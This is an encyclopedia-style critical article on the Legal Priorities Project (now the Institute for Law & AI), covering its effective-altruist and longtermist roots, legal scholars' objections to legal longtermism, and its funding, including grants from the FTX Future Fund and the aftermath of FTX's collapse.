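# Criticism of the Legal Priorities Project's longtermist and effective altruist roots

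## How the Legal Priorities Project began, and who paid for it (2018–2021)

A small group with ties to Harvard Law School founded the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a legal research non-profit, in 2020. It is now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The founders wanted legal scholars to choose topics where legal work would do the most good, and they thought much of that good lay in protecting people who may live far in the future. This programme is called legal longtermism.

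The idea for LPP, and much of its early money, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Effective altruism and its interest in the far future have many critics, but few of them mention LPP. They mostly criticize the movement as a whole or its philosophy. How far their criticism applies to LPP's small group of lawyers depends on what those lawyers believed, how they worked and who paid them.

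### The ideas

Longtermism is the view that positively affecting the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Someone who holds only the first view can still think that a present injustice sometimes comes first, but that position is much harder to defend under strong longtermism.

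An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship would qualify, but a war that killed a billion people might not if the survivors could rebuild. The field therefore ranks dangers in an order that surprises outsiders. According to John Bliss, in *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, but at only 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Bliss, a law professor who observed LPP from the inside for five months in 2021 and 2022, adds that such figures are highly speculative. Ord's total for the century is 1 in 6, while the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested less than 1 in 100.

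The people Bliss interviewed, at LPP and similar organisations, gave him two kinds of reason why extinction would be so much worse than a very large disaster. The first is that a catastrophe of this size would kill or ruin a great many existing people, and that work against it also helps against smaller catastrophes. The second concerns people who would never get to exist. If their existence has any real value, and their lives would tend to be worth living, losing them all would be an enormous loss because they could heavily outnumber the living. A lawyer can accept the first reason without taking a position on the second, which rests on contested philosophy.

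### From a student group to an organisation

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project arose in autumn 2018 in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Jonas Schuett, one of the founders, announced it as "a new EA organization" on 30 August 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The announcement named Christoph Winter, of the Mexican university ITAM and Harvard, as the project's leader. The other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe (OpenAI and the research group GovAI), Eric Martínez (MIT) and Schuett (Goethe University Frankfurt). Bliss describes the founders as students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, though by August 2020 only Winter was still listed with a Harvard post.

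By then they had registered a charity, taught a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a first summer research fellowship. They were considering founding a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years. Schuett described the larger aim as a new academic field, "legal priorities research", with two levels. At the upper level, researchers would work out which problems legal scholars ought to study, and at the lower level they would do legal research on those problems. The model was global priorities research, which uses philosophy and economics to address the same sort of question.

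Schuett named four cause areas: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme risks from climate change, and better institutions and decision-making. He wrote that the choice was "influenced by the longtermism paradigm". The phrase "longtermism paradigm" comes from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, whose research agenda bases the paradigm on how vast the future of humanity and other sentient life could be. Being "influenced by" the paradigm is a loose commitment. Schuett did not commit LPP to strong longtermism, so an objection that works only against the strong view does not automatically apply to LPP.

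The post received 179 points in votes, more than any other entry listed on the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page. Commenters expressed very little doubt. One noticed that the website looked like OpenAI's, and LPP replied that OpenAI had been an inspiration and that the team had checked with the company, which saw no problem. Another proposed recruiting law graduates whose firms had postponed their start dates because of the pandemic. LPP more or less declined, because it wanted to build the field's reputation with good work first and was wary of growing too fast. Nobody asked whether people who do not yet exist can have legal interests, or whether a legal charity should be working for them. But these were readers of an effective altruist forum, so their silence is poor evidence of what lawyers in general would have thought.

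### Choosing causes

Public-interest lawyers usually begin with a cause that comes from a community's grievance or their own political convictions. LPP's members tried to begin without one, an attitude that effective altruists call cause neutrality. Bliss called their procedure "priorities methodology". It starts from moral first principles, such as raising well-being or reducing suffering. Many of the people he interviewed leaned towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but most were reluctant to embrace it fully.

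They then compared causes on three criteria from a 2015 book by MacAskill. Importance is how many people a problem affects, and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem already gets, which matters because extra effort on a problem many people already work on tends to bring diminishing returns. Tractability is whether anyone can feasibly reduce the problem without causing moral harm that cancels the gain.

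In a comment under the 2020 announcement, a reader asked why nuclear war was not on the list. LPP replied that it was considering the subject, but that it was looking for relevant, neglected and tractable areas, and nuclear security might be less neglected than the others.

Bliss describes a more consequential case from early in his study, when LPP was concentrating on engineered pandemics. These could sicken and kill vast numbers of people, governments were paying them little attention, and there was some evidence that litigation could help, for instance against unsafe laboratory practices. The team also considered AI highly important and neglected, but less tractable.

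Ord's figures illustrate how much the ranking depended on judgements about tractability. He puts AI at three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. If both problems are equally neglected, pandemics rank higher only if a given amount of legal work would remove more than three times as large a share of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk. (Nothing suggests that LPP's team did this calculation, and they may not have used Ord's numbers.) Nobody can measure either share. A lawyer can sensibly judge whether courts are likely to hear a claim against a careless laboratory, but that is far from estimating what percentage of extinction risk the work would avert. The ranking also changed when LPP later saw new openings for legal and political work on AI and moved its attention there. Bliss reasonably regards this readiness to change course as a strength of the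 method, but it also means that the ranking at any given moment depends heavily on the team's sense of what is feasible.

His evidence for the early preference is a set of internal LPP documents that outsiders cannot check. In public, Schuett put AI governance first on his list in August 2020, and the research agenda also put AI first four months later. Neither list was presented as a ranking, so both could be consistent with his account, but someone reading only the published material would not have guessed that pandemics came ahead of AI.

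Members chose a legal strategy by the same reasoning, working backwards from a distant goal to what had to happen first. In one internal document that Bliss saw, the goal was a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". The document acknowledged that this was "far too vague to guide our decision-making", so it broke the goal into steps. For policy-makers to know and value research on existential risk, LPP would need relationships with them and affiliates in policy careers. To get those, it would first need ties to organisations already doing policy outreach.

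Scholars of public-interest law had complained for years that lawyers in the field rarely set priorities explicitly, which helps justify what can look like an elaborate process for a small non-profit. Bliss cites a 2008 study by Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14% of public-interest law organisations went through extensive formal decision-making processes.

### The research agenda of January 2021

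LPP published its research agenda on 6 January 2021, a few weeks later than planned. *Legal priorities research* (Winter et al., 2021) first argues that choosing causes carefully in legal research is important and neglected, then sets out LPP's philosophical foundations and method. The second part covers the areas LPP planned to work on (AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research") and suggests projects and reading for each. The last part discusses two areas LPP might work on later, space governance and animal law.

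Climate change, one of the four areas announced four months earlier, was no longer a main heading. Nuclear security was not listed even as a candidate for later, although LPP had told its questioner that a list of areas for further exploration was coming and that the subject was "definitely a promising consideration".

Bliss reads Winter and colleagues as grounding the protection of future generations primarily in utilitarianism, but also in deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue ethics (the ethics of good character) and other traditions of moral and political philosophy. This breadth protects their position somewhat, because a critic who refuted utilitarianism would still have to answer the claim that we owe duties to our descendants, which many people who have never heard of longtermism accept.

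The utilitarian strand does show, however, in some of the concepts. One reader of the Legal Priorities Project's January 2021 post picked out its definition of "pleasure risks", or p-risks, as risks of an outcome that would "prevent pleasure on an astronomical scale". Taken literally, the definition could cover a long and peaceful future in which nobody suffered, merely because it contained far less pleasure than it might have. That makes sense to someone who adds up well-being across all of time, but it is harder to see how a lawyer trained to ask who wronged whom should use it. Still, defining a category does not commit anyone to building a legal programme on it.

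The pages on animals are closer to ordinary legal scholarship. The authors call it a mistake "in both directions" that specialists in animal law ignore the long term and longtermists ignore other species. They ask, for example, how conservation statutes such as the American Endangered Species Act might protect the welfare of individual animals as well as the survival of populations. They say it is highly uncertain whether incremental or fundamental legal change would do animals more good, and they expect the best approach to be a mixture of the two.

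The acknowledgements list thirty people for comments, feedback and support. One is Gabriel Bankman-Fried, whose brother Sam's crypto business later financed the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker. The Fund did not open until February 2022, and Gabriel's inclusion in the acknowledgements is not evidence of funding.

The post announcing the agenda drew 58 points and four comments, and nobody challenged the philosophy. Two readers praised the work, a third complained that they couldn't select text on the first three pages of the PDF, and LPP promised to fix that.

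### The early money

LPP's first known donor was Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency derivatives exchange BitMEX. In LPP's announcement, Schuett reported, without giving amounts, that the team had raised two rounds of funding from Delo "at the advice of Effective Giving", an organisation that advises wealthy donors. Federal prosecutors indicted Delo on 21 September 2020. In February 2022 he pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act by wilfully failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme at BitMEX (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*). A New York court sentenced him to 30 months' probation on 15 June 2022 (Willkie, *BitMEX executive sentenced to 30 months’ probation for AML violation*, 2022), and he received a pardon on 27 March 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Clemency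 Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*).

Both rounds of funding preceded Delo's indictment, which came three weeks after the announcement. None of the comments under the announcement, including later ones, mentions Delo.

Two gifts to LPP in 2021 totaled $400,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $265,000 in the first half of the year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement, gave the other $135,000. Only two of the 27 grants in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report are larger.

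These two sources were connected. In the same round in which he supported LPP, Tallinn also gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund to fill a gap in their budget. The Long-Term Future Fund's payment to LPP is dated 2 April 2021, so it may well have come from other people's donations, and its managers made their own decision. Still, critics of effective altruism often complain that the movement as a whole depends on a few people who made fortunes in technology. LPP's early funding, as far as it is public, fits that description, since two of its three known backers were such people and one of them, Tallinn, was also a large donor to the third, the Long-Term Future Fund.

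Tallinn's 2021 grant was for general support, so LPP could decide how to spend it. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant that year paid for operations and for new staff to do "longtermist academic legal research", which tied the new jobs to longtermism. It also funded growth, though LPP had told a reader of its first announcement that it was being careful not to grow too much.

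## What legal scholars object to in longtermism, and the replies

By 2021 LPP was hiring people to do longtermist legal research, which raised the question of whom those lawyers would be working for. Scholars who object to such work also ask what it takes away from people suffering injustice now, whether the number of possible future people can outweigh every claim of people alive today, and why so small a group should set the priorities. Hardly any of these scholars were writing about LPP. Most of what outsiders know about how LPP's members saw these objections comes from Bliss.

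### Bliss's study

Bliss spent his five months at LPP as an ethnographer, observing how its members worked and talked and taking detailed notes. He sat in on 59 online meetings and read internal documents. Over three years he also interviewed 53 people at LPP and other organisations working on existential risk, and went to more than twenty conferences and workshops.

Besides the priorities methodology, he found that people there valued doubt. They asked for counterarguments to their own plans, distrusted anyone who sounded too certain and were reluctant to call themselves "longtermists". He said they questioned assumptions far more than the academics he was used to.

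Bliss acknowledges that he was not a neutral observer. He generally agrees that existential risk matters, and after the ethnography he kept attending LPP's meetings and contributed to its strategy discussions. He invited participants to comment on a draft, and he accepts that his good relations with them probably influenced some of his interpretations. In a review of its work in 2022, LPP lists him as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency and counts *Existential Advocacy* among its own papers, although his university paid for the study. He is therefore a very good source on what LPP's members said in private, but less reliable on whether they were right. His criticisms deserve more weight than his praise because they went against his sympathies.

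### Accountability to people who do not exist

A lawyer normally acts on a client's instructions, and a dissatisfied client can complain or find another lawyer. The objection is that people who do not yet exist can do none of this, so anyone who claims to represent them is really following his or her own opinions without anyone able to object.

Lawyers have misjudged what clients want even when the clients were alive to tell them. Bliss cites a 1976 article by Derrick Bell, who argued that civil rights lawyers pressed for integrated schools when many Black Southerners cared more about the quality of their children's education.

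LPP's members discussed the problem at length. Some denied that they "represented" future generations at all, because representation implies a duty to a client who can communicate. One suggested the term "internal accountability", meaning that the lawyers would answer to the integrity of their own moral reasoning and their commitment to having the most impact. That concedes most of the objection, since someone who answers only to his own reasoning is not accountable in the usual sense. Some of Bliss's interviewees themselves worried that accountability to future people alone could turn into a self-interested and biased use of their method.

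A better reply made the more modest claim that, even without instructions from future people, we can know they will want to survive, have their basic needs met, and make their own choices rather than inherit irreversible ones. The law already lets guardians act for infants on similar grounds, but courts can supervise a guardian and remove a bad one. No court supervises people who appoint themselves guardians of future generations. The reply also works better for a permanent dictatorship, which would harm people who were going to exist anyway, than for extinction, which would leave nobody to have unmet needs.

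The legitimacy of acting for the future also came up in "Longtermism and the Law", a 2022 symposium on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law. Daniel Bertram asked when a court may legitimately rule on future affairs, and proposed that it may do so to preserve choice. Oren Perez discussed the tension between binding future governments to long projects and letting each generation decide for itself. The summaries of their posts do not mention LPP, but neither man came from a group hostile to it. The symposium grew out of a conference that LPP and the University of Hamburg organised in June 2022, and the conference's *Call for Proposals* (2021) referred prospective speakers to LPP's research agenda. LPP lists five of the posts among its own publications, and Bertram was writing a new chapter of its agenda.

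In one of those five posts, Christoph Bublitz and LPP's Christoph Winter proposed that when the law allows several acceptable answers, the court should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. Their proposal shows why legitimacy matters. A living litigant with an equally good legal argument would lose to future people, and the judge would have to work out what was good for those people without hearing from them. Bertram's condition is narrower and easier to defend than this rule.

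Lawyers can avoid part of the difficulty by representing living people who will see some of that future. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law in 2021 after living people, many of them young, challenged it. The year before, an American appeals court had turned away 21 young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States*, ruling that it could not give them a remedy. Young plaintiffs can instruct a lawyer, but their own interests cover only decades, and longtermists are usually concerned with much longer periods.

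### Distraction from present injustice

Critics of longtermism argue that work on future catastrophes comes at the expense of work on today's injustices, because lawyers' time, donors' money and politicians' attention are limited. They add that the injustices are certain and the catastrophes speculative. One of Bliss's interviewees had heard a version of this argument from lawmakers, who asked how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

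Interviewees also told him that some diplomats from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) seemed somewhat resistant to proposals about existential risk. The interviewees attributed this to a sense that the proposals drew attention away from problems the diplomats' own populations already had, and to distrust of the rich countries where the theories came from. This evidence is second-hand, but the interviewees had no obvious motive to invent resistance to their own cause.

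LPP responded by supporting teaching and new groups in those countries. A Kenyan member led an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to his survey, their views had "changed drastically" and they rated people in the far future as the cause deserving most concern. The result counts against the idea that longtermism can appeal only to comfortable people in rich countries. But the man who taught the course also ran the survey, and students may come to care about a subject after studying it for eleven weeks, whatever its merits.

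Stephen Humphreys makes a related argument about climate law in *Against future generations* (2022). He objects to the way the UN climate convention and climate debate base present responsibilities on what we owe to future generations. In his view, this blurs important boundaries and avoids "concrete urgent existing responsibilities towards those alive today" while appearing to accept responsibility for an abstract future. For example, a rich country could promise future generations a liveable planet and still refuse to pay for flood damage abroad. His abstract mentions neither LPP nor longtermism, and the convention he criticises is decades older than LPP.

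Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla (2023) replied to Humphreys in *In Defence of Future Generations*. They drew on indigenous law and on environmental case law and practice to argue that thinking about duties between generations is broader and subtler than he had allowed, and that it could help make international law more just. They also wanted scholars to work with communities on the front line of climate change, to keep the discussion close to real experience. Humphreys (2023) answered them and a second critic, Peter Lawrence, in *Taking future generations seriously*, and debated the three co-authors on the journal's podcast, EJIL.

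The abstract of the reply by Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues does not mention LPP either. LPP could borrow only part of their defence, because they tie the future to communities that exist now and can speak for themselves, while LPP's priorities methodology gives front-line communities no special standing. Their reply shows that a lawyer can care about future generations without being a longtermist. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* also attributes much of judges' growing willingness to consider future generations to climate change.

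To turn the distraction charge against LPP itself, a critic would have to show that its work took something from present claimants. This is hard to show for money, because the Long-Term Future Fund was never likely to pay for housing lawyers, and global health and poverty still received the largest share of effective altruist giving, by the figures Bliss cites. The charge is stronger for governments, since officials who spend time on extinction have less time for other problems. Even there, present and long-term concerns sometimes overlap. In the 2022 symposium, Mark Eccleston-Turner argued that the world could not prepare for the next pandemic without fixing deep inequalities in global health.

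### The arithmetic of future lives

Some longtermists estimate that the future could contain 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) human lives of normal length. On that estimate, a project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 10¹⁰ (ten billion) lives. That is more than the number of people now alive, so by this reasoning the project would be worth more than saving all of them from certain death.

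No one alive today has a claim that can outweigh that. LPP spent about $1.1 million in 2022. At $5,000 per life saved, the top of the range that Bliss reports for effective health charities, the same money could have saved about 220 people. To match them, LPP would have needed to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 45 trillion. Nobody could disprove a donor's belief that it had done so.

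The conclusion assumes both that possible people count fully and that it is right to add up tiny chances across enormous numbers of people. Courts usually compare the claims of the parties before them instead, and a tenant about to lose her home has a far stronger individual claim than someone whose chance of ever existing might rise by one in a million. Regulators, however, routinely add up costs and benefits, and in 2022 LPP ran a writing competition on how regulatory cost-benefit analysis should account for existential and catastrophic risks.

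The argument also depends on how long humanity will last. If Ord's one-in-six risk for this century were all extinction risk, and it stayed as high in every later century, humanity could expect only about five more centuries after this one. With ten billion lives in each, the future would hold about 50 billion lives, a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶. The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that high risk in every century reduces the value of surviving any one of them. Ord answers that the danger can fall sharply if humanity gets through the present period. His position is therefore consistent, but the very large numbers depend on whether the risk does fall.

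| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by one in a million | Cut needed to match 220 lives saved today |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 8,000 | 1 in 36 million |
| 50 billion future people, if the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century | 50,000 | 1 in 230 million |
| 10¹⁶ future people | 10 billion | 1 in 45 trillion |

The first row assumes that extinction would come within the lifetimes of people alive today. On that assumption, work against extinction could be worth its cost even if future people didn't matter, which is longtermist lawyers' best reply. The practical difficulty remains, because no one could tell a reduction in risk of one in 36 million from a reduction of one in a trillion.

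Ignoring people in the distant future is hard to defend too. American regulators discount future benefits, counting them less the further away they are. At a rate of 3% a year, one life today would be worth about 2.6 million lives 500 years from now. Few people would accept that if asked directly.

Most of the people in Bliss's study were unpersuaded when he proposed the label "astronomical value accountability" for LPP's approach, partly because it seemed to imply strong longtermism, which most of them were uncertain or sceptical about. Some reminded themselves that $5,000 spent on an event could have saved a child's life. That comparison matters only to someone who does not take the figure of 10¹⁶ at face value, because one life is negligible next to that number.

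General critics of longtermism have objected to much the same ideas. Émile Torres attacked the philosophy in a short book with a title questioning whether the great tragedies of history were "mere ripples". *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* concedes many of the criticisms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom but defends newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's. By Bliss's account, LPP's members were closer to the newer versions.

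### Narrow membership and expert rule

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk in general, a field in which they had both worked. They argued that its most influential approach rests on a moral outlook that does not represent humanity at large, and they wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. The worry is that a small group of similar people will share blind spots, and that nobody has authorised them to decide which dangers matter most. Bliss cites Cremer and Kemp among critics who think that effective altruists and existential risk researchers do not welcome certain fundamental objections.

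Surveys support the point about membership. In 2020, 70.5% of respondents in the effective altruist community were male and 75.9% identified only as white. LPP was more international than most organisations in the field. The dozen or so members who attended its internal meetings included people from Africa, Australia and Central and South America, though most were from Europe and the United States.

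The Legal Priorities Project's (LPP's) 2022 summer institute was also international, with 35 participants from 18 countries, but it was narrow in another way, because applicants who already knew LPP's ideas were much more likely to get in. LPP set up the course to reach people with less previous exposure to those ideas, and 402 of the 473 applicants had little or none. It admitted 14 of them (about 3%) and 21 of the other 71 (about 30%). That gap is large for a course meant for newcomers, but it does not prove that LPP selected for agreement, since familiar applicants may have had more relevant experience. LPP also said that its main bottleneck in hiring was a shortage of senior researchers who already knew longtermism or existential risk.

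Emily Jones (2025) makes a similar complaint about environmental law in *No Future for Future Generations*. She argues that international environmental lawyers who speak of future generations mean only some humans and no other species. Her abstract does not mention LPP, but LPP's research agenda partly answers her point about other species by discussing animals. As for humans, one of Bliss's interviewees said the aim was to treat everyone as equal, "not just in space, but also in time", though Jones would presumably ask who gets to decide whom "everyone" includes.

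The reply to the charge of expert rule is that these experts constantly argue with one another. Bliss thought they did, although one participant feared that people might be too nice to disagree. But debate among colleagues who share a method does not make them answerable to outsiders, and some of his interviews suggest that they are not. One interviewee thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the prevailing values of people alive today, because human minds are biased against noticing unlikely disasters and distant people. The biases are real, but anyone who reasons this way can dismiss almost any public disagreement as a bias. Others said that they played down their uncertainty when they spoke to policy-makers, who "will not like" the way effective altruists talk, so the officials who had to act on the advice heard less about its weaknesses than the people giving it did.

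Bliss acknowledges that the group's privileged backgrounds may have limited its appreciation of present suffering. He recommends bringing in more people who have experienced injustice, both for legitimacy and because they might notice what others miss. He also wants to keep a core of advocates who hold firmly to the priorities methodology as the movement grows. These aims conflict because broad movements usually rely on strong emotion and a shared identity, which LPP's members distrusted. Bliss leaves open how far the movement should expand.

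### The survey of legal academics

LPP's researchers used surveys to answer the suspicion that their ideas appealed only to a small circle. For *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), Eric Martínez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 American adults. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their legal system protected various groups and how much it should. In both surveys, they wanted the law to protect humans in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. American liberals and conservatives largely agreed.

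Among the academics, 74.5% agreed that the law could predictably and feasibly influence the future at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed for 1,000 years. According to the Environmental Law Institute, 68% saw a reasonable legal basis for granting standing (the right to bring a case) to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% saw one for people living after that.

Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism was "a democratic mandate". That goes too far, because the questions did not make anyone choose between groups or pay for anything, and respondents also wanted more protection for animals and foreigners. Riley Harris, who summarised the academic survey for the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the academics thought the present generation should have more protection than future ones. That view is compatible with a great deal of law to protect future generations,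 but it is hard to reconcile with strong longtermism. The academic sample was also narrow for a mandate, since 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal and only 5.2% came from Africa.

The survey is evidence against calling the basic idea absurd, since many legal academics find it reasonable, though it doesn't show that the law can steer the distant future. A pseudonymous reader of Martínez and Winter's post doubted that it can, because complex events are hard to foresee and moral views change, and suggested that a lawyer who could do it would be a clairvoyant. Harris mentions an estimate that constitutions last about 17 years on average. He also points out that 55% of the academics thought environmental law could help people a thousand years from now, but only 41% thought the law in general could. Environmental law is part of the law, so some answers probably depended on how the question was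 worded. When asked about particular dangers, 84% thought the law could help with climate change and 56% with artificial intelligence, the lowest figure for any of the risks.

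## The FTX Future Fund grants and the effects of the collapse (2022–2023)

LPP's spending rose from $439,049 in 2021 to $1,144,643 in 2022, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which uses LPP's registered name. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto business financed, awarded LPP more than LPP spent that year. The business went bankrupt in November.

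### Three awards

Published lists of the Fund's grants include three to LPP. In April 2022 the Fund awarded LPP $480,000 to hire two people and run a summer institute in Oxford, and in June it awarded $700,000 for a year of operating costs. The third grant, $138,000 for an essay contest, was a regrant, meaning that someone outside the Fund's staff recommended it and the Fund supplied the money. The contest's organisers hoped to inform American government rules on cost-benefit analysis.

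The awards total $1,318,000. This was a large sum for LPP, which raised about $1.3 million from all sources in 2022. It equaled about 1% of the $132 million that the Fund had spent on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute, ABI (2023).

The near match between the two totals does not prove that LPP received all three awards. The Fund's staff resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and said the Fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Some university researchers never got the money the Fund had promised them.

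The April award is the most likely to have arrived. In its report on 2022, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) listed late funding for the summer institute as one of the year's problems. The money came through only in late April, which fits the date of the award, and the institute went ahead in September. LPP also ran the contest and awarded prizes. There is less evidence about the $700,000. According to Intellispect, a site that republishes tax data, LPP reported no grants still owed to it at the end of 2022, so by then it had either received the money or stopped counting on any unpaid part.

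A calculation in LPP's 2024 tax return, reproduced on the site Siviq, gives some reason to doubt that all three awards arrived. To show that it has broad public support, an American charity calculates how much each private donor gave over five years above 2% of the charity's total support. For LPP, the 2% threshold was about $219,000, and the amounts above it totaled $986,231. A single private donor who gave $1,318,000 would alone have exceeded the threshold by about $1,099,000. So either LPP did not receive all the money, or some of it came through a source that the calculation excludes, such as another public charity.

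The possible shares of LPP's income are therefore far apart. The table compares four combinations of awards with the $1,458,617 in contributions that LPP reported to the tax authorities for 2022. (That figure is somewhat higher than the "about $1.3 million" in its own report, and LPP did not explain the difference.)

| If LPP received | Total | Share of its 2022 contributions |
|---|---|---|
| The April award only | $480,000 | 33% |
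| The April award and the contest money | $618,000 | 42% |
| The April and June awards | $1,180,000 | 81% |
| All three | $1,318,000 | 90% |

Even the lowest figure would make FTX a major donor, but LPP's public report does not name it as a donor. In a note at the top, LPP offers major donors and close collaborators a private version with "additional confidential updates", so they may have learned more.

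### The effect on LPP's reputation

In its public report of May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project described the FTX crisis as a cause of damage to longtermism. It said that legal academia and policymakers had since become "less receptive to work explicitly focusing on longtermism", and that this made it harder to establish legal longtermism.

This is LPP's own impression. LPP did not count rejected papers or cancelled meetings, and the survey of legal academics came out before the collapse, so it cannot show whether opinion changed. Still, LPP had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage to its own cause in a report that also asked readers for donations.

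The effect of the loss of goodwill is harder to judge. LPP gave it as one of several reasons for changing its research priorities. It also said that AI was advancing faster than it had expected, and that it had already made much of the case for protecting future generations and expected further work on the subject to achieve less. Either of these other reasons could have moved LPP in the same direction even if FTX had never failed.

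LPP paused most of its outreach after September 2022, about two months before FTX collapsed, because it had the equivalent of only 1.1 full-time staff for the work. The collapse therefore did not cause the pause, though anyone comparing LPP's public activity in the summer of 2022 with the following winter would see a sharp drop and might well blame FTX. Interest had been healthy before the pause, with 67 researchers applying for 29 places at LPP's conference on longtermism and the law. Its newsletter had about 1,000 subscribers by the end of the year.

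### Stolen money

After the collapse, critics complained that effective altruism had spent stolen funds, let donors set its agenda, and relied on too few donors. These complaints were aimed at the movement as a whole rather than at LPP in particular, and some apply to LPP better than others.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. Federal prosecutors had accused him of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. On this view, charities that took FTX's grants were spending customers' money.

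Nothing suggests that LPP knew of the fraud when the Fund made its awards, months before the bankruptcy. It would be unreasonable to expect a small legal charity to have discovered what FTX's investors missed. It is harder to say what a recipient should do after learning of the fraud.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research non-profit, disclosed in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation, the Fund's parent. It said the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors and promised to set it aside and return it. In 2024, ARC reported that it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs.

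ARC added that its decision was unusually easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was more complicated for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have done, and had poorer prospects of raising more.

LPP was probably closer to that second position. It had held its summer institute and paid its staff for most of the year. At the end of 2022 it had $743,811 in cash, so it could not have repaid all three awards if it had received them. Donors had restricted $385,139 of its net assets to particular uses, which left $342,659 to spend freely, less than the April award alone. Full repayment could have closed LPP, and its employees would have suffered for a fraud they had no part in. LPP still should have said what it had received, which would have cost very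 little.

The Legal Priorities Project may have had a legal reason not to discuss its grants in public, since FTX's bankruptcy estate might demand the money back. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the pool of assets that will go to creditors) can demand the return of certain payments the company made beforehand, which is called a clawback. This can apply even to a recipient who did nothing wrong, because someone who received a gift usually gave nothing of equal value in return. By spring 2024 the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them.

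The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, which gave it until November 2024. A recipient that had not been sued or agreed to extend the deadline by then was largely safe. LPP's silence in 2023 is therefore easier to defend than its silence after 2024.

No known public statement or tax summary shows that LPP returned any FTX money or settled a claim. At the end of 2022 it reported total liabilities of $64,829, less than half of the smallest award, so it had not recorded a debt to the estate for the full amount of any award. Its expenses were slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022, so they are unlikely to have included a large settlement. The detailed list of expenses for 2024 contains no repayment or settlement.

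LPP's net assets fell by $501,853 in 2023, although it spent only $153,354 more than it took in. The other $348,499 of the decline came from outside its ordinary income and spending and remains unexplained. LPP's cash fell by even more than its net assets, so this was probably not just relabelling. LPP might have returned an unspent grant to a donor, transferred money to another organisation or corrected an error in an earlier year's books. The amount matches none of the three FTX awards, and nothing in the tax summaries connects it to FTX, so it would be wrong to call it a repayment.

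This evidence does not support the accusation that LPP knowingly took stolen money. The criticism of LPP's openness has some merit, because ARC disclosed its grant and still dealt responsibly with the bankruptcy.

### An agenda set by donors

LPP published its longtermist research agenda more than a year before the Future Fund opened, so the simplest version of the second complaint cannot be right. The Fund's staff presumably chose LPP because they liked its existing agenda.

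Donors can still influence an organisation by deciding which of its plans go ahead. LPP received the money for its summer institute so late that it had to organise the event "with extremely tight deadlines". The essay contest is a better test of donor influence because it had a political purpose. American agencies use cost-benefit analysis to decide which regulations are worth their cost, and a change in how they count very unlikely disasters could affect many rules. A critic could reasonably suspect that a crypto billionaire's fund was buying scholarship to support a change it wanted.

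The way LPP ran the contest weakens that suspicion. LPP removed authors' names from the entries, and its staff did not review them for the contest. The judging panel included Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard Law School, Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois and Rich Theroux, a retired senior economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. They would have had little to gain from pleasing the Fund. The six prizes awarded ranged from $2,500 to $30,000.

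Blind judging could not correct for the assumption in the competition's title, "Improving Cost-Benefit Analysis to Account for Existential and Catastrophic Risks", that existing analysis needs to take more account of these risks. Someone who thought that agencies already worried too much about remote disasters could have entered, but the title did not encourage it. The winner, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, had been a summer fellow at LPP in 2021, and that fellowship inspired his entry. The judges did not see his name, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but it does suggest that people who already knew LPP's ideas had an advantage. It also shows that LPP was encouraging this kind of work before the Fund existed.

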